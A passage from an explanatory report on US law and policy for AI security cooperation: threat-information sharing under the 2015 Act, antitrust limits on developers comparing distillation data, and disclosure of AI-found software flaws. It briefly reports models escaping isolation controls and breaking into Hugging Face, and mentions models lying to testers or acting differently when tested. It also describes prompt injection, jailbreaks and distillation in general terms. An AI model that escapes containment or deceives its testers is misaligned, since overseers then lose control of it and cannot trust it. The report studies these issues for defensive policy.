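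A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its information. Congress excluded actions that the First Amendment protects and any action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service", so that breaking a website's rules would not by itself count as a threat.

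An attacker's address is the easiest case. If the group scans Alder's network from that address or uses it to control malware, the address helps identify hostile activity on the list. It remains an indicator even if it points to a particular person, because the sender only has to remove personal details not directly related to the threat.

A flaw in another firm's product is an equally clear case, as the letter about Norfield's upload page illustrated. The developer may share it even if Norfield would rather keep it quiet, unless a contract forbids it. But the Act protects the sharing of a flaw, not the methods used to find it. K&L Gates notes that since May 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors to decline charges under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop private lawsuits or state prosecutions, and any administration can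 change it. A team that tests Norfield's program on its own machine faces little legal risk, but it would face more if it tried the exploit on a hospital's live server.

Most malicious prompts should qualify too, at least in part. A prompt that tells a model how to get past the upload page describes a method of exploiting a flaw. Text that a stranger plants in a document to hijack an AI agent is a method of defeating a security control. But the word "necessary" limits how much of a conversation qualifies. A two-hour conversation may contain five lines that a defender needs, surrounded by stolen records, small talk and failed attempts. The developer can share those five lines with confidence but would struggle to justify sharing the rest.

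Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and it is open to dispute whether they count as cyber threat information. They do if the safeguard is a "security control", which the Code defines as a control against unauthorised efforts to harm a system or its information. A safeguard against writing exploits fits this definition fairly well, because it protects the systems that the exploits would attack. A safeguard against explaining how to make a nerve agent fits less well, because it protects people, and defeating it doesn't stop any computer from working.

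A developer could argue that any jailbreak harms the model's integrity, since the model no longer behaves as its owner intended. This is plausible, but it would make much ordinary misuse a cyber threat, which the exclusion for consumer terms suggests Congress wanted to avoid. The same jailbreak often works for many forbidden requests. A developer that has seen attackers use one to write malware has a much stronger case than a developer that has only seen it produce offensive jokes.

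Distillation is a harder case. A developer might notice thousands of accounts sending systematically varied questions, apparently to train a rival model on the answers. If these are consumer subscriptions and the users have only broken a ban on training competing models, the exclusion for consumer terms probably applies. It may not apply to business customers, because their terms are arguably not consumer terms. It also does not apply if the users did something beyond breaking the terms, such as stealing API keys, because it covers only conduct that involves nothing else.

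Even if the exclusion doesn't apply, the pattern must still describe a threat to a system or its information. The developer would argue that distillation is an attack on confidentiality, because it extracts abilities that the developer keeps secret. The other side would argue that the system worked normally and the developer sold every answer. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, says he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires, but would "absolutely" like Congress to add definitions for things like distillation attacks. Until Congress does, a developer can share evidence of stolen keys or hacked accounts with more confidence than evidence of the questioning pattern alone.

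Whether the Act covers sharing a model's unexpected behaviour in testing depends on what the model did. When OpenAI's models got past isolation controls and broke into Hugging Face, they exposed a flaw in the controls and a method of defeating them, and they caused harm that another company might need to understand. The Act's definition of a threat doesn't require a human attacker. But a model that lies to a tester, or behaves better when it suspects a test, hasn't defeated a security control or endangered a system, so the Act probably doesn't cover telling other developers about it, even though they might badly want to know. The near misses that SAFE's backers hope to collect may or may not be covered, because an agent that probes a boundary and fails may have revealed a weakness or only something about the agent.

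### A law that keeps expiring

Congress originally set the Act to expire on 30 September 2025, after almost ten years, and it lapsed that day during a wider fight over government funding. Lawmakers restored it in November, let it lapse again briefly at the end of January 2026, and then extended it to 30 September 2026 in an appropriations act. DiMolfetta (2026) reported the next extension, to 11 December, in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

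The latest proposal came on 8 December, three days before that deadline. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reported that leaders of the House Appropriations Committee had introduced a bipartisan bill to fund the government through 19 March 2027 and extend the Act again. The bill was not certain to pass. *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027* (Smith, 2026) reported that House leaders planned a vote the next day under a fast procedure that needs a two-thirds majority. Senate leaders wanted a much larger package that would include the annual defense bill.

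The defense bill might include a longer renewal. In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries had asked Congress to use the bill to extend the protections through 2035. The House had put an extension in its version, according to Global Finance, but the Senate had yet to agree.

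If the Act lapses, companies keep their protection for what they shared earlier, because it still applies to actions it authorised before it expired and to information obtained through them. But suppose a developer sends CISA an attacker's address on 11 December, the Act lapses, and the developer sends new prompts from the same attacker on the 14th. The Act protects only the first message. Congress can backdate a renewal to cover the gap, as Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security Committee, proposed during the first lapse. However, a lawyer deciding on the 14th whether to approve the second message can't count on Congress doing so.

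The Congressional Research Service warned that without the Act's explicit permissions, private exchanges of threat information and the market for outside security services "may collapse". But Daniel told Roll Call in October that there had not been "too much change" without a long-term renewal, though the uncertainty had possibly discouraged organisations from starting to share. Daniel heads a sharing group, so he mostly sees companies that have already committed to sharing. Legal doubts would be most likely to deter organisations that never joined, and his group can't easily count those.

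### The dispute over renewal

A long renewal has support from both parties, and the Trump administration has repeatedly asked for one. Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, has blocked it. He wants to attach an amendment that would make it illegal for officials to pressure social media companies into restricting speech. His complaint dates from the Biden administration, when CISA tried to influence how platforms moderated posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election.

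Peters accuses Paul of confusing the Act with the agency that shares its initials. Peters has a strong case based on the Act's wording. Under the Act, speech protected by the First Amendment can't be a cybersecurity threat, and nothing in it lets an agency demand information from a company or make a grant or contract depend on receiving indicators. But Paul's amendment targets what officials do outside the Act, and a popular law with a deadline gives Paul a chance to pass it. Someone could support such a speech rule and still think it a poor reason to leave hospitals and developers unsure whether they may exchange warnings.

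Paul's position will weaken in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Matishak expects Senator Maggie Hassan to lead the committee. Hassan co-sponsored Peters's bill to extend the Act through fiscal year 2035 without changes.

Civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union, objected to the Act itself when Congress debated it in 2015, saying it would let companies give the government personal information without a warrant. The Act's permission to share overrides every privacy statute. A company must remove only personal information that it *knows* to be irrelevant, so it has little reason to check for anything its software missed.

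Critics also worried that sharing would let police receive private messages that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. Homeland Security must pass indicators from its automated system to several other agencies, including the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence, and it may delay or modify them only under controls that all the agency heads have agreed to. Prosecutors can then use the indicators in fraud and identity theft cases that have little to do with the original attack.

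Supporters answer that the information must be necessary to describe a threat, that agencies must destroy personal details they know to be unrelated to permitted uses, and that officials who knowingly break the rules face sanctions. They can also point to recent inspector general reviews, which found no case of personal information being shared in violation of the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service.

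That record is reassuring about the past decade, when much of what was shared consisted of malicious addresses, websites and file fingerprints. It is weaker evidence about prompts, which may include stolen files and whatever ordinary users tell a chatbot about their health, employers and families. Filtering names and telephone numbers out of a list of addresses is much easier than deciding which parts of a long conversation a defender needs. The reviews also measured compliance with the Act, whereas the critics object that the Act permits too much.

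This makes it harder to fix the definitions for AI. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act doesn't specifically address artificial intelligence. Congress could either name new kinds of threat or write more general language that would also cover later technology. Peters's first bill would do neither. His second would backdate the protections and rename the Act. A House bill that passed its committee unanimously would make selected changes and extend the law through 2035. Daniel prefers a medium-term renewal of the current text, to give Congress time to work out what AI companies need to share.

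Taking that time is worthwhile because every addition to the definition of an indicator widens both the permission to share information despite privacy law and the protection from lawsuits. If Congress declared all jailbreaks to be indicators, a developer could send the government the prompts of a novelist who had jailbroken a model to write a forbidden scene. A narrower amendment could cover jailbreaks that help someone attack a computer system, and distillation through stolen or fraudulent accounts. It would leave out some behaviour that developers would like to compare, such as a model deceiving its testers, but they can often describe that to each other without disclosing any customer's messages.

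## Can competing AI developers share without breaking antitrust law?

Suppose the AI developer sends a rival the internet address used by the criminals who attacked Alder Hospital, and the rival blocks it. No customer is worse off, so an antitrust claim over that message would probably fail. But then the rival says the same people opened forty accounts through a reseller, and suggests that both companies stop dealing with that reseller. Someone else notes that both companies' next models will be better at writing exploits, and asks whether each could delay release by a month to give hospitals time to install patches.

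All of this might make hospitals safer. Antitrust law, which protects competition between companies, treats the address, the boycott and the delay very differently.

### Why talk between rivals is risky

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal in themselves, or *per se*, because they nearly always harm customers. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or produce less, and some group boycotts. Once a claimant proves such an agreement, the companies can't defend it by pointing to its benefits.

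Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason, asking how much the agreement harms competition and whether it also helps. They normally judge exchanges of information this way, and the result depends heavily on what is shared. Sharing a planned price or release date might help two companies compete less hard, but sharing an attacker's address doesn't.

Antitrust law gives safety arguments less weight than an outsider might expect. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that forbade its members to discuss prices until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and a trade body can't overrule Congress. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an August 2026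 Just Security article in favour of changing the law, says that a joint delay of new models could look like an agreement to produce less, and that public safety is a weak defence even under the rule of reason.

Approval from federal agencies removes only part of the risk, because a reassuring letter from the Justice Department doesn't bind private claimants or state attorneys general. Customers and competitors can sue under federal antitrust law for three times their losses. States also have their own antitrust laws, which their attorneys general and often private claimants can enforce.

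AI developers have already faced such a suit. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly responded favourably. Six days later, four subscribers sued the four companies in California on behalf of other paying users, as Huamani reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They claim an agreement to slow down makes their subscriptions worth less. They don't object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking the government for an exemption.

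The subscribers may struggle to prove an agreement, since praising a rival's essay is not obviously a promise to do what it recommends. Even so, a company lawyer who reads the complaint will probably be more cautious about the next call to a competitor.

### The cybersecurity precedent

Companies had similar worries about sharing information on ordinary cyber threats. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, found that lawyers had made some companies hesitant to share this information with competitors. That April the agencies issued a joint statement that antitrust was not, and should not be, a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing. They reasoned that technical details of an attack are very different from prices or business plans.

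The statement didn't bind private claimants or states. Congress went further 20 months later with an antitrust exemption in the 2015 Act. Under the exemption, companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes, or help each other to prevent, investigate or limit a cyber threat. It also covers state antitrust laws where they are consistent with federal law.

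Congress also listed conduct the Act does not permit, including price-fixing, boycotts, and exchanges of customer lists or information about future competitive planning. The developer can send its rival the attacker's address, but the Act doesn't protect an agreement to drop the reseller or delay a model. The exemption expires when the rest of the Act does.

Just Security concedes that the exemption may not have changed much about what antitrust law allowed. The exemption's value was legal certainty, which is hard to measure. A company lawyer can approve a message in minutes if a statute plainly covers it, but analyzing market effects may take weeks.

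In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors, leaving companies with less general advice. In the guidelines, the agencies had promised, with exceptions, not to challenge collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 percent of the market. The leading AI developers would probably have exceeded that share, so they mainly lost an official explanation of how the agencies think about joint projects, rather than firm protection. The agencies have asked for public comments on a replacement, but as of August 2026 they had issued no guidance on AI security.

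### Distillation as the test case

The existing rules are not enough for adversarial distillation, because detecting it means comparing information about customers. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at copying Gemini's reasoning. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was getting around its access restrictions, but gave no comparable total. These figures are self-reported and count different things, so they can't be used to work out which developer lost most.

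A distiller can spread its questions over many accounts and several developers so that no single company sees anything alarming. Useful clues for developers to compare include account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts, according to a CNAS list quoted in Just Security. A hashed prompt is a fingerprint of the text that lets two developers check whether they have received the same prompt without showing it to each other.

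Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation. The Forum's sharing agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and concerning capabilities that are unique to the most advanced models. But in June the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation. Because of antitrust concerns, he said, they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

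This division roughly follows the law. Comparing fingerprints of suspicious prompts is an exchange of information, which courts would judge by its effects. To counter distillation, developers might agree to ban certain customers, cap how much anyone can ask, or hide more of a model's reasoning from all paying customers. Those would be agreements about whom to serve and how well. A developer can take any of these steps alone without much antitrust risk, but distillers may then move to a competitor that hasn't taken them.

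Whether the 2015 Act already protects the exchange depends on whether distillation data counts as a cyber threat indicator, which is doubtful where the accounts have only broken a developer's terms. In written testimony, Meserole asked for clear guidance on which security information companies can share under antitrust and export control law. (The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and he did not endorse a particular bill.)

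In September 2026, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation. An official warning could help a developer show that it had a genuine security reason for contacting a rival, but those agencies don't decide what antitrust law permits.

How much danger better sharing would prevent is uncertain. Meserole testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut the lead to between four and six months. The UK's AI Security Institute found that closed models' lead over openly released ones in cyber abilities had also narrowed, from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Neither comparison separates the effect of distillation from that of the trailing developers' own research.

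### The July 2026 bill

On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to extend the cybersecurity approach to AI. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced it in the House. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists six risks that developers could work on together:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an organisation that one of them controls, steals, distils or weaponises AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
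- AI substantially helps someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or causes people to lose control of it, with a likely serious effect on security or public health.
- AI becomes substantially harder for the people responsible to monitor, restrict or shut down.
- AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the harms above.
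- AI is open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

Unauthorised access expressly includes systematically questioning a model to copy its abilities. This would settle much of the argument about distillation by Chinese companies. It might not cover an American start-up that copies a model to save money, unless the copying also created a substantial risk of a listed harm.

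The bill would protect companies that exchange information and assistance about a covered risk, or that agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI. Just Security's reason for including delays is that if several companies have similar models and only one offers its model to everybody, distillers can copy that one, and the others gain little by restricting theirs to trusted customers.

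Either way, a company would have to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk, though an insubstantial part of its action could serve another purpose. A company that received information would also need internal controls to prevent that information from being used for anything else, such as sales.

| What the developers do | Risk without an exemption | Under the 2015 Act | Under the July 2026 bill |
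|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange an attacker's address | Low | Exempt | Exempt if it concerns a covered risk |
| Compare accounts and prompts used for distillation | Depends on the details shared and their effects | Uncertain | Exempt if it concerns a covered risk |
| Jointly refuse a customer | High; may be illegal in itself | Not protected | Barred as information sharing; possibly allowed as a limit on use |
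| Jointly delay a model | High; may be illegal in itself | Not protected | Exempt for a covered risk, after notice to the Justice Department |

Before a joint delay begins, the companies would have to tell the Justice Department in writing which risk they are addressing and how far the restriction goes. They would not have to wait for approval, and the bill sets no limit on how long a delay may last. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove their purpose, or if the delay was likely to increase the covered risks overall. The notice would be exempt from public-records requests, so customers might never learn why a model was delayed.

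Senator Banks's office (2026) says the bill he sponsors creates a "narrowly tailored antitrust safe harbor" that preserves existing protections against price-fixing and monopolisation. The text does rule out both, along with boycotts, in the provision on sharing information and assistance, but not in the provision on joint delays and limits. Several members of the Frontier Model Forum also run large cloud services. If they agreed not to host a competitor's openly released model on the grounds that it was dangerous, they could argue that they were only limiting its use, though they would still have to prove their motive. Congress could easily close this gap by applying the same prohibitions to both provisions.

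The bill also omits two items from the 2015 Act's list of forbidden exchanges, customer lists and future competitive planning. These omissions are probably necessary, because developers can't trace fraudulent accounts without discussing customers or coordinate a delay without discussing release plans. But information about customers and future plans is also among the most useful to a cartel.

### Would an exemption protect collusion?

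Companies have often used safety as a cover to keep out competitors. In 1980, manufacturers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's annual meeting with people who voted against approving plastic conduit for a widely used building code. In 1988, the Supreme Court upheld an antitrust judgment against the largest of those manufacturers. AI developers could do something similar by agreeing that only expensive safeguards make a model fit for release.

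The Trump administration has voiced the same suspicion. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said, as his personal opinion, that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption want "barriers to entry" to protect their position (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the administration's similar reaction to the companies' requests for a broad exemption. On the left, Hanley and Rao call the request "a ruse" (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026).

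Much of this criticism is about a coordinated slowdown, which would affect every customer and could last for months. It applies less to an exchange of hashed prompts. The sponsors have put both in one bill, which makes the less controversial half harder to pass.

Developers also have a commercial interest in stopping distillation. A company that copies a model's abilities can offer them cheaply or for free, which hurts the original developer's revenue but often benefits customers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the related point that Amodei's essay appeared while Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. Supporters of action against distillation openly make the economic case. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports that a sponsor of a separate bipartisan bill for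 federal guidance on distillation stressed how expensive it is for American companies to stay ahead.

The July bill handles mixed motives with an exclusive-purpose test. A developer that wanted to protect both hospitals and its profits might fail the test if courts apply it strictly, even if the cooperation was useful, but applying it loosely would give weak protection against collusion. A developer might also have to hand over years of internal e-mails before a court decided which motive mattered. The 2015 Act is much more reassuring because it offers prompt dismissal of claims over sharing.

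The Frontier Model Forum has six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), and smaller companies complain that they can't easily check whether those members' warnings about distillation or open models are fair. The bill's supporters reply, correctly, that it would protect any company, including those without a legal department. But the bill would not require the large developers to share with anyone else. A condition requiring participants to offer urgent warnings to affected non-members on reasonable terms would help, although it would also make a leak more likely.

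### Is new law necessary?

Some people who know the field think developers already have enough freedom to cooperate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied to Amodei that the companies needn't wait for an exemption to begin safety work. Antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing routes leave more room for coordination than the dispute suggests. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, although several wanted guidance. One thought a technical standards organisation could handle safety concerns under current law. Another warned that if agencies begin to trade off competition against safety, other industries will ask them to do the same for other goals.

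Writing in Just Security, Schnabel and Crane accept that current law presumably allows some sharing, but argue that uncertainty prevents it in practice. Researchers who find a problem in several companies' models may need to talk the same day, while a formal opinion from the Justice Department or the FTC often takes months. Their evidence is mostly private comments from developers' employees and public statements by the developers' representatives. Schnabel and Crane also have a stake in the outcome. They had drafted their own proposal through the Law Reform Institute a year earlier, and the institute supports the bill and advised its sponsors.

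Antitrust fears may also be an excuse, since companies have other reasons not to help their rivals. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI argued for the bill on this basis in a statement published by Representative Whitesides's office, saying that once sharing carries no legal risk, companies "lose the excuse for staying silent".

Agency guidance seems the better first step for information sharing. The agencies could publish examples of what companies may share, such as hashed prompts, stolen keys and the addresses of fraudulent accounts, and explain which safeguards they expect. They did this for cybersecurity in 2014, and they can revise guidance faster than Congress can amend a statute. If companies still held back because of private lawsuits, that would be good evidence for a narrow exemption that covers only information sharing. Joint delays raise a much larger question about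 who should decide how fast AI develops, and requiring companies to notify the Justice Department but not to get its approval is a weak check on an agreement to delay.

The bill's prospects look poor for now. The House version had five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors by late July, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), but neither version appears to have advanced since. Earlier in the year, senators had also secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026), but no such exemption appears to have become law. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January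 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

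## What happens to a software flaw once an AI finds it?

An AI developer that finds a flaw in someone else's software mainly needs to reach the person who can repair it, who is rarely a rival developer or a government official. That person may work on the security team of a vendor like Norfield, or may be a volunteer who maintains open-source software (code that anyone can read and reuse) after their day job. AI has made flaws much easier to find, but it has helped less with checking reports, writing fixes and installing them, so flaws now pile up between these steps.

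### From a guess to a repair

A model's initial finding is only a guess. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) uses "candidate" for every distinct crash or suspected flaw that its Claude models produce, before anyone has sorted them. Somebody must then reproduce the fault, work out whether an attacker could reach it, and check whether anyone has reported it before. In Norfield's case, this took the AI developer's team a few days.

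The finder then writes to the vendor privately and sets a date for publishing the flaw. According to Anthropic, the date is conventionally 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch appears if the patch comes sooner. The developer that wrote to Norfield on 8 June would have published in early September if Norfield had done nothing. Since Norfield released its patch on 10 August, the developer would hold back the technical details until about 24 September, to give hospitals time to install the patch. The delay wouldn't have helped Birch much, because attackers can work out a flaw from its patch.

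OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws in open-source and commercial products, whether AI agents find them or staff come across them while using other companies' software. Its disclosure timelines are open-ended by default. A fixed deadline pressures a vendor that would rather ignore a report, but it can hurt users when a willing maintainer has fifty other reports to deal with. AI makes the choice harder because it adds to the maintainer's queue but also raises the chance that a criminal finds the same flaw before the deadline.

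PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) recommends a strict order for fixing and disclosing a flaw: add the fix to the code, release a new version, publish the advisory, submit it to a shared database of PHP flaws, and only then announce it. If maintainers announce the flaw before the release, attackers learn about it while users still can't remove it. Composer, the standard program for installing PHP packages, blocks the versions that an advisory lists, so some users are protected without reading the advisory.

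A flaw usually also gets a public identifier, most often a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which the nonprofit MITRE runs with CISA funding. The number lets a hospital's scanner, Norfield's advisory and a government warning refer to the same flaw. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adds severity scores and lists of affected products in its National Vulnerability Database. GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code, publishes its own advisories. CISA keeps a shorter list of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

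In April 2025 the government almost let MITRE's contract to run the CVE catalogue lapse. A year later NIST stopped trying to analyse every new CVE record and began to prioritise flaws that attackers already exploit and flaws in software that is critical or used by federal agencies. A small hospital that relies on NIST's scores to decide what to patch first may now find that some flaws have no score.

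The last step is installing the fix, and nobody has a good count of how often that happens. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that many commercial products contain open-source code, but few vendors document which code they use. When attackers began using a flaw in the logging tool Log4j in 2021, CISA and private companies spent months finding and fixing affected software. A volunteer's fix may therefore reach Birch only after a vendor has noticed it, added it to a product and released an update. Attackers are quicker, because they can use AI to write an exploit for a new flaw within minutes, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The security firm Mandiant found in March 2026 that patches came an average of seven days after exploits.

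### How many flaws get fixed

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected defenders early access to its model Mythos Preview. It later expanded the programme to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Defense One (2026). Anthropic also searches open-source software for flaws and publishes running totals. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629 of the flaws.

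| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models produced a candidate | 37,966 | |
| An outside security firm reviewed it | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| The firm confirmed it as real | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| The maintainer got a report after that review | 1,862 | 31.0% of those confirmed |
| The maintainer got a report directly from Anthropic, without that review | 3,225 | 8.5% of candidates |
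| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
| The maintainer replied | 3,635 | 71.5% of reports |
| The maintainer released a fix | 629 | 12.4% of reports, 1.7% of candidates |

Checking the findings is the first bottleneck. Six outside firms review them for Anthropic, and about three quarters of the candidates have been neither reviewed nor directly reported. The 94.2 percent can't be applied to these, because Anthropic prioritizes findings that look critical or severe. Somebody else may also have already reported a "real" finding, or a maintainer may not fix it because attackers can't normally reach the code.

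The drop from 6,009 confirmed findings to 1,862 reported ones is more worrying, because it means maintainers have not heard about roughly 4,100 confirmed findings through this route. Some will be duplicates, but Anthropic says that limited capacity has delayed reports on many real flaws. Until a report arrives, the maintainer can't start repairing a flaw that someone outside the project already knows about.

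Fixing flaws is the second bottleneck. In May, Anthropic had 23,019 candidate flaws, had reported 1,596 flaws across 281 projects, and knew of 97 fixes, according to figures copied to an open-source security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Over the next 164 days, the share of reported flaws with a known fix doubled from 6.1 to 12.4 percent, but the number without one tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. Anthropic added about 21 reports a day and about 3 known fixes.

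These numbers have changed over time. Anthropic lowered three of its totals in November after discovering that many reports repeated its other findings, and the May total may have contained similar duplicates. At one point between May and November, the security firm VulnCheck counted 202 fixes and 245 entries that Anthropic had withdrawn.

Some of the missing fixes are not due yet, because many reports are recent. Others may exist without Anthropic knowing, since maintainers sometimes repair a flaw quietly. Anthropic's 733 public identifiers can't be used to count fixes. They consist of 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories, and one flaw can have both, sometimes before it is patched.

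In other ways, the totals overstate progress. A fix counts when the maintainer releases it, even if users such as hospitals never install it. The headline figures also combine critical and minor flaws, and they leave out commercial products, so they exclude whatever flaws Glasswing's members found in their own code. Most importantly, nobody knows how many of the unrepaired flaws criminals have also found, and the harm from the delay depends on that number.

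The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. The company's public ledger partly addresses this. For each of 7,349 entries, Anthropic publishes a hash, a fingerprint of the finding's details that anyone can check against those details once the disclosure period ends. This makes it hard to rewrite a finding afterwards, but it doesn't help anyone judge the findings that are still secret, which are most of them.

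### The people who write the fixes

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had a much easier time fixing flaws found by AI. Its paid security engineers know the code and could test a reported flaw, fix it and release the fix without waiting for anyone else. In April 2026, Mozilla announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws it had found with an early version of Mythos Preview. An older Claude model had found 22 for a previous release. The 271 figure isn't comparable to Anthropic's 5,087 reports, because Mozilla counted flaws it had already fixed. The CVE catalogue also has fewer than 271 records for these flaws, because Mozilla groups many memory errors under one number.

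Volunteer maintainers have no dedicated team to handle flaw reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used download tool curl, ended its cash rewards for such reports in January 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-written ones. Better models have since produced more correct reports, but these take longer to handle. A maintainer can close a false report in an hour, while a correct one may take days because somebody has to write the fix, test it, adapt it to older versions and arrange the release. Anthropic acknowledged in May that several maintainers were severely short of capacity and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

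Reporting flaws more slowly eases the load on maintainers, but it leaves users exposed to anyone else who runs a similar model. It is better to send a report with most of the work already done. In OpenAI's programme Patch the Planet, security engineers review findings before maintainers see them, then help to write patches and tests. Each project starts with a consultation with the maintainer. OpenAI says that the security firm Trail of Bits committed its entire research organisation to the first phase, which suggests that the approach needs a lot of skilled labour.

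The PHP flaw that Calif and Wiz each found in autumn 2026 had that kind of help. Cloudflare, one of the companies that prepared protections, can filter out attacks on customers who haven't installed a patch yet, which is what Birch needed for twelve days in August. To do that, it has to learn about the flaw before the public does, and every extra company that knows makes a leak more likely. OpenAI's later response plan lets the maintainers decide who hears first. This at least gives the decision to the people who understand the code, but it is a lot to ask of a volunteer who has never handled an emergency.

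PHP is famous enough to attract expert help. For less prominent projects, companies have set up shared services. The Linux Foundation runs Akrites with support from Anthropic and Microsoft. The security firm Chainguard started Athena with partners including Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, and IBM and Red Hat launched Lightwell. The US government then set up its own service.

### Gold Eagle

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. The clearinghouse is supposed to keep organisations from searching the same software twice, find and confirm flaws, decide which to fix first, and help distribute patches. AI companies and operators take part voluntarily. The order also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local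 utilities get security tools.

A separate part of the order set up a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough to qualify. The order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence for releasing a model.

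The clearinghouse opened in July as Gold Eagle, led by the Treasury. At the time, the administration had not specified who would oversee daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Anyone can report a flaw through VINCE, and organisations that want a larger role can apply. The water industry's sharing centre takes part and told its members that they could apply by e-mail, according to WaterISAC's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026). Anthropic has said it will participate. Officials said that developers of openly released models would also participate, but did not name them, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

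Gold Eagle handles reports of software flaws. Companies should still report attacks in progress through the usual channels. CISA describes it as an automated front end that removes duplicates and sorts large batches of AI findings, while people with a single ordinary report continue to use VINCE. If the AI developer had sent its Norfield finding there in June, Gold Eagle could have linked it to reports about two competitors with the same missing check and moved it up the queue. It could not have ordered Norfield to write a patch or Birch to install one.

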